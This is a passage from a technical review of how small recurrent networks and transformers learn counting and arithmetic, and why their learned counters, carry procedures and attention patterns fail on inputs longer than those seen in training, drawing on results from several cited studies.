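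The account also helps explain why training is so unstable. To count far, the distance must shrink slowly, so A must be just above −1 and B just below it. But −1 is also where a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling. Near this value, a small change in the weights can change the network's behavior completely, and gradient descent makes large, erratic adjustments. Wiles and Elman saw their networks lose the solution in this way. After three million training symbols, none of the 20 networks was still correct beyond n = 11.

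Changing the weights by other means worked better. Wiles and Elman extended their best network to n = 85 with small manual adjustments to its recurrent weights. Wiles and colleagues also describe a search that kept new weights only if they improved predictions. At one point, a network went from n = 42 to n = 49 without training on the lengths in between. Both results suggest that these networks had a sound mechanism but badly tuned rates.

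### Brackets the network never saw

Rodriguez also ran network 2 on the string aabaabbb. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, this string is balanced but mixes the two, whereas in aⁿbⁿ all the brackets open before any close. The training data contained no mixed strings, but the network correctly predicted the end of this one.

This follows from the mechanism if a b undoes the effect of an a wherever it occurs. An automaton that had only memorized the training strings wouldn't be expected to get it right. But the test is small. The string has at most three open brackets at once, well within the depths seen in training, and Rodriguez gives only one other example, aabaabaabbb. As printed, that string has six a's and five b's, so it isn't balanced and is presumably a misprint.

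Rodriguez's later paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (2001), extended the analysis to tasks that also require networks to copy and store counts. One network stored the count in something like an explicit memory. Others stored it in slight displacements of the state's path, where it is much harder to read.

### Counters in LSTM networks

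An LSTM can keep a count in a number that grows, which avoids the precision problem. Each unit has a memory value c, known as the cell state, which changes after every symbol:

new c = f × old c + i × g.

In an LSTM, the forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change g lies between −1 and 1. If both gates equal 1, and g is 1 for an a and −1 for a b, then the cell state c is the number of unmatched a's. A GRU sets its new state to a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1, so none of its units can count without limit.

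In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) drew this distinction from the equations and then trained both types of network. Each network had ten units and had to judge whether a whole string had the form aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 100 in training. In the LSTM, some units clearly rose with each a and fell with each b. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, and the error grew with length.

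The GRU had no clear counting unit and made errors even within its training domain. It accepted strings with one b too many for n above 38 and strings with two too many for n above 97. On 1,000 random strings with n up to about 200, many of them near misses, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. The LSTM therefore counted further than the GRU, as the equations had implied.

They don't imply that the LSTM will fail at 256. Predicting that requires knowing how far its gates are from their limits. A gate reaches exactly 1 only if its input is infinite, or large enough for the computer to round the result to 1. Weiss and colleagues found that training had not pushed the gates that far, so the LSTM might, for example, add 0.99 for each a and subtract 0.98 for each b.

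Such errors add up. Suppose each a adds exactly 1 and each b subtracts 0.995, an error of 0.005. After 100 a's and 100 b's, the counter is at 0.5 instead of 0, halfway between "finished" and "one more b to come". After 200 of each, it is at 1, and one extra b brings it back to about 0. The LSTM made this kind of mistake. If its threshold was also half a unit, a failure just after n = 256 corresponds to an error of about 0.002 per pair of symbols.

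In automata, the drift between states may stabilize. But nothing pulls a counter's value back to the nearest whole number, because every value it passes through is a valid count, so its eventual failure is much easier to predict.

### Failures at 1,000 symbols

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, looked for this failure in single-unit LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks (a simple design in which the unit replaces negative values with zero but has no upper limit). They trained the networks on 10,000 balanced bracket strings of 2 to 50 symbols. After each symbol, the network had to indicate whether any brackets were still open. A string counted as correct only if every answer was right.

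The table gives averages over ten networks of each type. For the ReLU type, these were the best ten of 30, because many did not learn the task at all.

| Type | Correct on training strings | Correct at 52–100 symbols | First error in strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | Symbol 917 |
| ReLU | 97.9% | 74.2% | Symbol 872 |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% | Symbol 473 |

No LSTM or GRU got a single one of the 100 longest strings entirely right. One ReLU network managed 4% of them.

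The late first errors overstate how well the LSTMs count. The networks only have to distinguish zero from more than zero, so a count of 40 that should be 43 causes no output error until the brackets start to close. In strings of this length from a later study by the same group, the correct count was zero at only 0.2% of positions, so an LSTM whose first error comes at symbol 917 may already have been miscounting for hundreds of symbols.

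To expose the errors, El-Naggar and colleagues built strings in which long runs of opening brackets alternate with equally long runs of closing ones. One has 500 of each, so the count should return to zero at symbol 1,000. They predicted from the equations that each type of network would fail differently. If an LSTM's forget gate stays below 1, the count shrinks slightly at every step, whichever bracket arrives, so it should reach zero early. Most of the LSTMs did fail shortly before symbol 1,000.

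A small leak is enough to cause this. If the gate keeps 99.99% of the count at each step and everything else is exact, the counter holds about 488 after 500 opening brackets and returns to zero after about 476 closing ones.

ReLU networks have no such gate, and their counts can be too high or too low. Most failed at symbol 1,000, where the count was still above zero, and others failed earlier. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because they subtract a relatively large amount when the count is high. These patterns fitted what El-Naggar and colleagues expected, which makes them some of the best evidence that a mechanism can predict how a counter fails. Those expectations concerned types of network, though, and didn't specify where a particular network would fail. An LSTM's design doesn't fix the direction of its error either, since the one Weiss and colleagues trained ended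 up with a count that was too high.

Networks with lower error on held-out strings of up to 50 symbols tended to have a later first failure, but this error explained only about half of the variation in the point of first failure among LSTMs and 9% among ReLU networks. Longer training did not solve the problem, because progress became very slow for LSTMs and remained erratic for ReLU networks. El-Naggar and colleagues also looked briefly for gates at their limits and found them in only a few networks.

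### Near misses and apparent counting

Whether a network seems to count can depend on the invalid strings in the test. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs to classify strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They used three sets of invalid strings, and they compared ordinary LSTMs with ones whose recurrent weights were random and never trained. In the untrained LSTMs, only the final step that turns the state into a verdict learned anything. These are the average scores for aⁿbⁿcⁿ over ten runs:

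| Invalid strings | Fully trained LSTM | LSTM with random recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| A limited number of edits away from a valid string | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many | 74.4% | 74.5% |

On average, training the recurrent part did not improve performance on near misses, although the best trained LSTM reached 87.5%. A score of 99% on random invalid strings is therefore very weak evidence that a network has a working counter.

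Dave and colleagues attribute the failures partly to how an LSTM reads its memory. The cell state can grow without limit, but it passes through tanh, which levels off at 1, before reaching the rest of the network. A count of 3 becomes 0.995 and a count of 4 becomes 0.9993. At higher counts, the differences soon become too small for the final step to use. An analysis of the cell state alone would miss this limit, because the cell state may still hold the count when the output can no longer distinguish it from neighboring counts.

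### Exact conditions for unlimited counting

For the simplest counters, it is possible to state exactly which weights count correctly at every length. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, did this for a ReLU network with one unit. Its value h changes as follows:

- After an opening bracket, new h = max(0, U × old h + a).
- After a closing bracket, new h = max(0, U × old h + b).

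The network accepts a string if h ends at zero. They proved that it counts correctly on every string if and only if U = 1, a is positive and b = −a. (Since h can't go below zero, the network ignores surplus closing brackets, and the target rule in the proof does the same.)

The conditions are necessary because violating them makes the network fail on long enough strings. If U is above 1, each step inflates the count, so a long enough balanced string leaves a nonzero count and the network rejects it. If U is between −1 and 1, the count levels off during a long run of opening brackets, then returns to zero before all of them have closed. If U is exactly 1 but a and b don't cancel, every pair of brackets adds the same small error, and the total eventually becomes large enough to cause a wrong answer.

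A network with weights set by hand to meet these conditions made no errors in any of the tests. None of the trained networks met them exactly. Even networks that started from the exact weights moved away from them during training, and they then got an average of between 0% and about 7% of the 1,000-symbol balanced strings entirely right, depending on how they were trained. When El-Naggar and colleagues varied the weights around the exact values, training error was lowest at other values, so gradient descent could work correctly and still not arrive at exact counting.

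Violating the conditions guarantees that a network fails on some string but does not identify which one. Five of the trained networks learned from strings with many surplus closing brackets, which keep the count low. They got every 1,000-symbol string of that kind right but averaged 3% accuracy on ordinary balanced strings of the same length. The highest count in a string averaged about 7 in the first set and 56 in the second. The count a network has to reach is therefore a better predictor of failure than string length.

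El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved a similar result for a network without the cutoff at zero, which only has to check that a string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. When they trained on longer strings, the weights came closer to the exact values but did not reach them. In one version of the task, average accuracy at 50 symbols rose from 69% after training on 2-symbol strings to 93% after training on 8-symbol strings.

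The same problem affects LSTMs. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* compares a hand-built LSTM with the best LSTM from 3,360 training configurations on aⁿbⁿ. The hand-built LSTM uses weights of 127 or more to saturate its gates, and it is correct for every n. The trained LSTM saw n only up to 21 in training and was correct up to n = 72. From n = 73 on, its count decayed and it accepted strings with one b too few.

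The researchers chose the network for its low error on a validation set that contained every n from 22 to 71, which makes its reach less impressive. It failed at lengths only slightly beyond those used to select it.

The two LSTMs have nearly the same error on the training strings. A third, trained without measures against overfitting, has slightly lower training error than the exact counter but generalizes worse than either. Penalties on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, are counterproductive here because the exact counter needs large weights.

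An inexact counter can still work somewhat beyond its training domain. In *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations*, networks trained on problems with counts up to 5 also succeeded with counts up to 9. The networks fed a running total back into themselves, and their states moved steadily along a line as the count rose. They generalized best when their activity stayed in regions visited in training and where their response was close to linear. Researchers can check whether this holds for a larger number before trusting a counter on it, but 9 is too close to 5 for small errors to build up much.

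### Networks selected for short descriptions

Lan and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the training objective. They scored each network by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to describe the training data with its help. Weights are written as fractions, so a weight of 1 takes few bits, while 0.995, which is 199/200, takes many more. A weight that is slightly off therefore gives a worse score than the exact one, unless it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds. The hand-built LSTM scores about 3,900 and the best trained one about 5,900 (lower is better).

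The score changes in jumps when a weight changes, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Lan and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which evolved 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations. The algorithm could also change the networks' design, including the number of units and the function each one applies. In the aⁿbⁿ network it found, the counting unit has no gates to saturate, no upper limit and only whole-number weights. The count therefore never drifts, which is why the proof from the weights holds for every n.

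In tests on the 1,001 lengths just beyond the training domain, it predicted every predictable symbol correctly. The best conventional network out of 84 configurations scored 99.8%. The gap is larger than it looks because these strings have about 500 b's on average, so a network that kept predicting b and always missed the end would also score 99.8%.

The search also produced provably correct counters for other languages. For aⁿb²ⁿ, the counter goes up by twice as much for each a. For aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, where the number of c's is the total number of a's and b's, a single counter treats every symbol that isn't a c as one more to match. The counter alone doesn't rule out a's and b's in the wrong order, such as abba followed by four c's, but the output weights do. Lan and colleagues found that these weights assign positive probability to an a only at the start or after another a, so the account also covers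 a kind of string that never occurred in training.

The method does not always find such a network. With 100 training strings instead of 500, the network it found for aⁿbⁿcⁿ was 96.5% accurate. For aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ, the best network reached 99.9%, and Lan and colleagues offer no proof for it. Strings with two kinds of brackets need more than a counter, because the network has to store which kind to close next. Lan and colleagues built a network by hand that does this, and it scored better than any network the search found.

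## Arithmetic networks on long carries, more digits and larger numbers

A counter stores a whole number in a single value, so a small error in its weights eventually makes the count wrong. Writing numbers in digits avoids this, because each place holds one of a few symbols however large the number is, but carries then become the difficulty. A carry can travel through any number of places, so a digit at the right end of a sum can change the digit at the left end. Long carries are rare in random sums, so a network can get nearly all of its training examples right without a procedure that handles them.

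### Adding one in binary

The simplest task with carries is adding one to a binary number. The target rule is to change the last 0 to a 1, change every 1 after it to a 0, and leave the digits before it unchanged. For example, 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). If there is no 0, the answer gains a digit, so 111 (seven) becomes 1000 (eight).

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues trained small transformers on this task in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023) and extended the work in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024). Each network has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer one symbol at a time. The largest training set ran from 1 to 131,072, which includes every number of up to 17 binary digits. Zhang and colleagues also added padding of random length to the inputs so that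 the networks trained on positions beyond the 17th.

The attention patterns gave a first hint of the procedure, as one head in the last decoder layer attended to the point where the copied part of the number ends and the run of 0s begins. Zhang and colleagues then tested what the decoder relied on by interfering with it as it wrote. When they changed symbols it had already written, it still completed the rest of the answer correctly, so it was not relying on those symbols. Changing position encodings had a much larger effect. Altering the position encoding of the symbol just before the carry made the network start writing a 1 followed by 0s at the next step. A similar change involving the position just before the end of the answer made it stop at once.

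From these results they reconstructed the procedure:

1. Work out from the input where copying should stop and where the answer should end.
2. Copy the input up to the first of those positions.
3. Write a single 1.
4. Write 0s until the end position.

For 1011, the network copies the first 1, writes a 1 and fills the last two places with 0s, which gives the correct result, 1100. For 111, the network has no prefix to copy and writes 100 instead of 1000.

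The network failed on every number made up entirely of 1s. In 91% of all its failures, the output was one symbol short, as with 100. The 91% describes the form of the errors, although the abstract of the 2023 paper presents it as the share of failures that the reconstruction correctly predicts. The figure does not come from predictions made before the test, and it does not measure fidelity.

The reconstruction also doesn't fully determine the wrong answer, though it identifies which inputs are likely to cause trouble. Taken literally, step 1 finds the length the answer needs, four digits for 111, and the remaining steps would then produce 1000. The missing digit comes from a detail that Zhang and colleagues observed in the network's behavior. Their notation has a special symbol for the leading 1 of a number. When there is nothing to copy, the new 1 belongs in the padding in front of the number,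 where the network could write either the ordinary 1 or the leading 1. It writes the leading 1 and then ends the answer one symbol too early.

Zhang and colleagues had apparently seen the failures before they applied the reconstruction to them. They report noticing that the network kept failing near the longest possible carry for each length, then say their analysis lets them predict this. Their explanation is therefore after the fact, but it is relatively strong because the reconstruction came from interventions on symbols and positions and was not fitted to the failures. They also point out that identifying these inputs beforehand requires understanding the procedure. Someone with that understanding could have predicted the failures before seeing them.

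The tests on hard cases went well beyond the training lengths, using random numbers of 18 to 41 digits along with hard cases that were not in the training set. The 100% and 91% figures probably come from longer inputs too, since Zhang and colleagues discuss them alongside graphs of performance beyond the training lengths. But length does not break the procedure, because it has nothing to copy even in 111. A test on random long numbers would almost never reveal the problem, because an 18-digit binary number has about one chance in 131,000 of being all 1s.

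The 2024 paper describes a second class of hard inputs, which consist of 10 followed only by 1s, such as 1011 and 10111. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trained network apparently handles both classes badly. The reconstructed procedure gives the right answer for the second class, so if the network often fails on long numbers of this kind, the account is incomplete. Both classes may be hard because they are rare in the training data. Duplicating these inputs in the training data improved performance on them considerably and did little harm to performance on other inputs.

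Networks that read and wrote the digits in reverse order, starting with the lowest-order digit, learned a different procedure. They write 0s up to the place where the first 1 belongs, write that 1, and copy everything after it. At each step, the decoder checks whether its own output already contains a 1. If this account is right, inserting a 1 too early should make the network start copying from there. The network copied without error in about 93% of cases and went wrong after a few symbols in the rest.

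Neither account applies to every network trained on the task. Networks trained with a smaller learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) followed the highest-first procedure less reliably on longer inputs.

### Chains of carries in decimal addition

In decimal addition, a column whose digits add up to 9 passes on a carry if it receives one. Several such columns in a row form a chain. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry, which passes through the tens and the hundreds to give 1000.

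Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analyzed a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. It trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to settle the leading digits before it writes the lower ones. By their account, it produces a typical answer digit from three columns:

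1. One head adds the two digits in the same column and ignores any carry.
2. A second head checks whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
3. A third head checks whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.
4. The rest of the layer turns the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations into the correct digit. Quirke and Barez inferred this last step and did not test it.

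This is enough for 45 + 55. The network detects that the tens add up to 9 and that the units produce a carry, so it outputs 1 for the hundreds digit. In 445 + 555, however, the thousands digit depends on the units, which are three columns away. The network detects that the hundreds add up to 9 and that the tens don't reach 10 by themselves, so it outputs 0 for the thousands digit. Its other digits are right, so the account implies an answer of 0 instead of 1000.

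Training results matched this. The network had low loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on sums like 45 + 55, and high, erratic loss on longer chains. Quirke and Barez say in their introduction that they predicted this rare failure through analysis and confirmed it by experiment. However, their paper reports the failure from the training curves before it reconstructs the mechanism. Before that, it analyses only what any method of addition must do, and shows that chains have to be resolved from right to left, which is a problem for a network that writes from left to right. So if they did predict the failure, they did so from the task and the order of writing. The mechanism later explained why the network could handle a short chain but not a longer one.

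These chains were also within the training domain, because the sums had the same number of digits as in training and Quirke and Barez had added extra chains to the training data. They also trained networks on 10-digit and 15-digit sums and found similar attention patterns, but each network handled only sums of the length it was trained on.

The account also implies a failure rate that can be checked against the network's accuracy. In a random sum, a column adds up to exactly 9 in 10% of cases and to 10 or more in 45%. The network should fail whenever a carry enters a pair of neighboring columns that both add up to 9, which happens in about 1.35% of random five-digit sums. The true figure may be lower, because the network uses a somewhat different procedure, which Quirke and Barez did not work out, for the first two answer digits. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke,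 Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer network, which is consistent with this estimate.

Their example of a failure does not fit the account above. They report that the network answers 0901 to 555 + 446, where the correct answer is 1001. The account gives 0001, because it lets the network carry from the units into the hundreds. A network that looked back only one column would answer 0901, and would get about 17% of random five-digit sums wrong. Both versions of the account predict a failure on 555 + 446, so on this sum only the specific wrong answer can distinguish them.

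### Resolving long carries with more layers

Quirke and colleagues found that adding more long chains to the training data made the one-layer network learn faster but did not reduce its loss, while moving to two layers with three heads each did reduce it. This supports the account that the failure comes from how far back the network can look, not from a shortage of examples.

They then analyzed 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers. Most of the training data was enriched with difficult cases such as long carries. On a million test questions, 29 of the networks made fewer than ten errors. These networks put each column into one of three classes: it produces a carry, it doesn't, or it is uncertain because its digits add up to 9. To resolve an uncertain column, they use the next one to the right:

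- If the left column is certain, keep its value.
- If it is uncertain, take the value of the column to its right.

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain, so together they remain uncertain. The units produce a carry, which resolves the uncertainty and makes the first digit of the answer, 1003, a 1.

The evidence for this mechanism is better than for the one-layer account. An automated search found all the required parts in each of the 27 accurate networks that could add (some could also subtract). In four networks that Quirke and colleagues studied closely, changing only the carry that decides a digit changed that digit and no other. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and neutralized the rest. This preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while keeping 48 random components preserved none. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found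 a similar division in other two-layer networks. The first layer mostly adds digits, and the second decides where to carry and applies the carries.

The rule for resolving carries works for numbers of any length, but the networks may not. Quirke and colleagues trained each network on sums with a fixed number of digits and located its components at particular positions in the sum. As with the network for addition modulo 113, the account is well supported but covers only the training domain.

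### Three-digit sums after two-digit training

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) tests what happens when the number of digits increases. It uses very small transformers trained on all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. Adding column by column requires 200 facts: the result for each of the 100 pairs of digits, with and without an incoming carry. All 200 occur in the training data, so a three-digit sum only requires the network to apply them to one more column.

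This also makes the usual test, which holds out a random fifth of the sums, uninformative. Shintani showed that a lookup table of the facts seen in the other four-fifths gets every held-out sum right.

The first obstacle was layout. The basic network got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but when Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Networks with four other ways of handling position, including one with no position information, stayed at or near 0%. Only training on both layouts helped, raising accuracy in the new layout to 44%, although accuracy in the old one was just 59%. This shows that layout was an obstacle, but the 44% is not evidence of generalization, because the training data now included those sums in exactly that form.

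Accuracy on real three-digit sums remained close to zero, and the next obstacle was the hundreds place. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so in the training data the hundreds digit of the answer always equals the carry from the tens, which is 0 or 1. A network that only writes this carry in the hundreds place makes no mistakes on these sums, but on 241 + 320 it would write 0 instead of 5 because the tens don't produce a carry.

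To test this, Shintani added examples aimed at the carry confusion and compared the result with a control that received the same number of duplicates of familiar examples. He measured the network's score for the carry value minus its score for the true digit. In three kinds of test, this difference was between +99 and +288 before the intervention, so the network preferred the wrong digit that the carry-flag account implies. The difference was between +102 and +336 in the control, and between −30 and −110 with the targeted examples. The evidence comes from outputs, scores and attention patterns, and Shintani did not trace the mechanism through the weights.

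After this repair, the thousands and hundreds digits were both right in 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. But the whole answer was right in only 3.3%, because the network rarely got the tens and units right as well. Shintani started from networks that had improved at handling carries and compared four equal-sized sets of extra examples. The table gives the share of three-digit sums with a fully correct answer.

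| Extra examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Answers of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits in the context of correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

More practice with the upper digits hardly helped, and practice with the lower digits helped most when paired with the correct upper digits. The remaining problem was therefore combining the two halves of the answer. The types of practice ranked the same way in a larger, two-layer network.

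The remaining errors were mostly in a single digit. In the larger network, when the upper two digits were right but the answer was wrong, only the tens digit was wrong in 95–97% of cases. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Training on examples aimed at this pattern raised accuracy on the hardest sums, those of 1,000 or more, from 66% to 82%, and beat the control in nine of ten pairs of runs.

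Shintani's stages are after-the-fact explanations, but they are unusually well controlled because the matched examples test whether each explanation identifies the right cause. Later stages provide less evidence about behavior beyond the training domain, because the targeted examples presumably bring three-digit sums into training. The carry-flag stage is the most useful for prediction, because anyone who noticed that the hundreds digit and the carry always coincide in the training data could have listed two candidate rules beforehand, along with the wrong digits that one of them would produce.

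### Arithmetic units for larger numbers

All of these networks treat digits as symbols. Another approach feeds each number into the network as a single value, so a larger number needs no extra positions. Ordinary networks of this kind tend to fail on numbers beyond their training range. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) introduces two components that can do exact arithmetic if their weights are whole numbers.

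Their addition unit computes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where each weight w must lie between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 adds the input, −1 subtracts it and 0 ignores it. The multiplication unit computes

(w₁x₁ + 1 − w₁) × (w₂x₂ + 1 − w₂) × … ,

with weights between 0 and 1. If a weight is 1, the corresponding factor is x. If it is 0, the factor is 1 and the input has no effect. A penalty during training pushes the weights toward these whole values.

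Anyone can read the mechanism of such a unit from its weights by checking how close they are to −1, 0 or 1. Madsen and Johansen (2019) had earlier introduced the sparsity error in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*. It is the largest distance from any weight to the nearest of these three values, so it is 0 if every weight matches one of them exactly and 0.5 if some weight is halfway between two.

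In the main experiment, networks were trained on lists of 100 numbers between 1 and 2 and tested on numbers between 2 and 6. Each network had to add up two overlapping blocks of the list, then add, subtract or multiply the two totals. A run counted as a success only if its test error was below that of a nearly perfect solution, one with weights off by 0.00001. The table compares the new units with the older ones they were meant to replace and with a plain linear network, which has no limits on its weights. Each row covers 100 training runs.

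| Operation | Type of network | Runs that succeeded | Average sparsity error of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | New unit | 98% | 0.0000004 |
| Multiplication | Older unit | 31% | 0.0006 |
| Addition | New unit | 100% | 0.00003 |
| Addition | Older unit | 100% | 0.23 |
| Addition | Plain linear | 100% | 0.25 |
| Subtraction | New unit | 100% | 0.07 |
| Subtraction | Older unit | 100% | 0.23 |
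| Subtraction | Plain linear | 7% | 0.18 |

For addition and subtraction, the check is a poor guide to extrapolation. Networks with sparsity errors around 0.23 succeeded every time, even though their weights were far from whole numbers. This is possible because the output depends on the combined effect of the networks' two layers. Suppose an input reaches the output along two paths, each with a weight of 0.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second. The input's total weight is exactly 1, so the sum is correct for numbers of any size, but the sparsity error is 0.5, the worst possible value. A better check would multiply the two layers together and examine the total weight of each input. In this addition task, the total should be 2 for an input in both blocks, 1 for an input in one block and 0 for any other.

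The results for multiplication look more encouraging, since the successful runs all seem to have weights close to whole numbers. But Madsen and Johansen report the sparsity error only for those runs, so nobody can calculate from the published averages how often a low sparsity error is followed by successful extrapolation. If the failed runs also had weights close to whole numbers, the measure would have no predictive value.

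There is a good theoretical reason to trust whole-number weights if the network is also accurate in training. A unit that adds the right inputs with weights of exactly 1 is correct for all numbers, much as the exact counters found by Lan and colleagues are correct for strings of any length. Training accuracy matters because a weight can settle on the wrong whole number. Madsen and Johansen therefore switch the penalty on only after a warm-up period, since an earlier penalty could pull a weight that should reach 1 toward 0.

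A network can also end up using the wrong operation. The older design, NALU, has a gate that is supposed to select either addition or multiplication. In experiments, the gate settled on one almost at random, regardless of the task. NALU networks succeeded in 14% of addition runs and no multiplication runs. Inspecting the network can reveal a gate that has settled on the wrong operation, but the sparsity error of the weights doesn't measure this.

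Whether training finds the right weights also depends on the range of the training numbers. In *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021), the older multiplication unit succeeded in none of 25 runs when it trained on numbers between 1 and 2. With numbers between 10 and 20, it succeeded in 88% of runs, with an average sparsity error of about 0.000002. The unit's design alone would therefore not have been enough to predict the outcome.

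As in the counters, small errors in the weights build up when a network applies the same unit repeatedly. Madsen and Johansen also trained networks to multiply two handwritten digits and tested them on sequences of up to 20. If the weight on each digit were 0.99 instead of 1, a 9 would count as 8.92. The product of two 9s would then be less than 2% too small, but the product of 20 would be about 16% too small. Their new multiplication unit worked on sequences much longer than those in training.

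In this experiment, another network read the images and passed numbers to the unit, and some solutions were unexpected. The image network could output 81 for a handwritten 9, and the multiplication unit could then recover the 9 with a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. The product would still be correct for sequences of any length, but the unit would fail a check of its weights. Madsen and Johansen added a second penalty to discourage such solutions, which made the weights easier to interpret.

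## Why transformers change behavior on longer inputs

A procedure that works on short inputs often fails on longer ones, even though a transformer uses the same weights at every input length. Shintani's networks, for example, failed on three-digit sums. Both the information about position and the way attention divides its weight across the input can cause such failures in almost any task.

### Positions outside the training range

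Singh and colleagues' copying head failed because it relied on position vectors that training had never fitted to the task. One remedy is to make training cover every position. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) packed several examples into each training input and shifted them along it, so that even short examples appeared at late positions. Another remedy, randomized position encoding, gives the symbols in a short input increasing position numbers drawn from a range that extends past the length of the longest test input. For example, five symbols might get positions 3, 18, 40, 77 and 90.

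After either change, the network has been trained on all positions, but it may still have learned to use them imprecisely. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Yongchao Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 10 digits and examined their errors on 11-digit numbers. The networks often used digits next to the ones they should have added. When a different layout put the matching digits side by side, the errors moved to neighboring places in the answer.

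Relying less on position helped transformers add longer numbers. With "index hints", 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the network can find the digits it needs by matching letters. Without the hints, none of the four position encodings tested worked on longer sums. The hints came from an ordered set of 102 symbols, and each training example used a random stretch of it, so training covered them all. The network still has a length limit, since a sum with more than 102 digits would need symbols it doesn't have.

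### Attention that thins out

Suppose an attention head gives one position a score that is g higher than the score of every other position. With n positions in total, the favored one gets a weight of

e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

For g = 6, the favored position gets about 0.96 of the total weight at n = 20, 0.67 at n = 200 and 0.17 at n = 2,000. Its share falls even though g stays the same, because the many small weights on other positions add up. It drops below half at about 404 positions, and each increase of 2.3 in g makes that length roughly ten times longer.

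Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that weights must thin out in this way in any standard transformer with a fixed vocabulary. (Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights.) The proof has three steps:

1. The input vectors come from a finite set, so their values are bounded.
2. Each layer applies continuous functions and takes weighted averages, which keep the values within bounds that don't depend on the length of the input.
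3. The scores are therefore bounded too. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no position can get a weight above e^δ/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

The proof doesn't cover heads that look only at a fixed window of positions, or designs in which scores can grow with length.

How soon the thinning matters depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average δ of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. At that length, a head with the average δ can put no more than about 7% of its weight on any one token. The largest δ was 14.78, which would let a head keep over 99% of its weight on a single token. To predict a head's behavior on long inputs, one therefore needs to know the size of the lead as well as that the head "attends to the largest number."

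They also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and report a feature of it. These are average accuracies over ten training runs:

| Items in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

This decline probably has other causes besides thinning. In a larger set drawn from the same distribution, the largest item tends to have a smaller lead over the second-largest. The head also sometimes gives the highest score to the wrong item. A correction that sharpened the weights whenever they were too spread out raised accuracy at 1,024 items to only 57.7%.

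### From thin attention to wrong answers

A transformer can answer correctly even when it pays little attention to the right position. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set a transformer's parameters by hand to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. Every position except the first contributes exactly zero to the output. As the string grows, the first symbol's contribution shrinks but keeps its sign, so the answer is always right, though the network's confidence falls toward 50%.

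Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact zeros. Chiang and Cholak therefore consider a flawed version in which every symbol contributes a value, +½ for a 1 and −½ for a 0, and the first symbol's value has e^g times the weight of any other. In an input of n symbols, the first symbol is certain to determine the sign of the weighted sum only if e^g is greater than n − 1.

On this account, the first strings to fail are those like a 1 followed only by 0s, which goes wrong at a little over 400 symbols when g = 6. In a random string the other votes nearly cancel, because their imbalance grows only with the square root of the length. Even at 40,000 symbols, the network would misclassify about 2% of random strings, so testing on random strings would greatly overstate its reliability.

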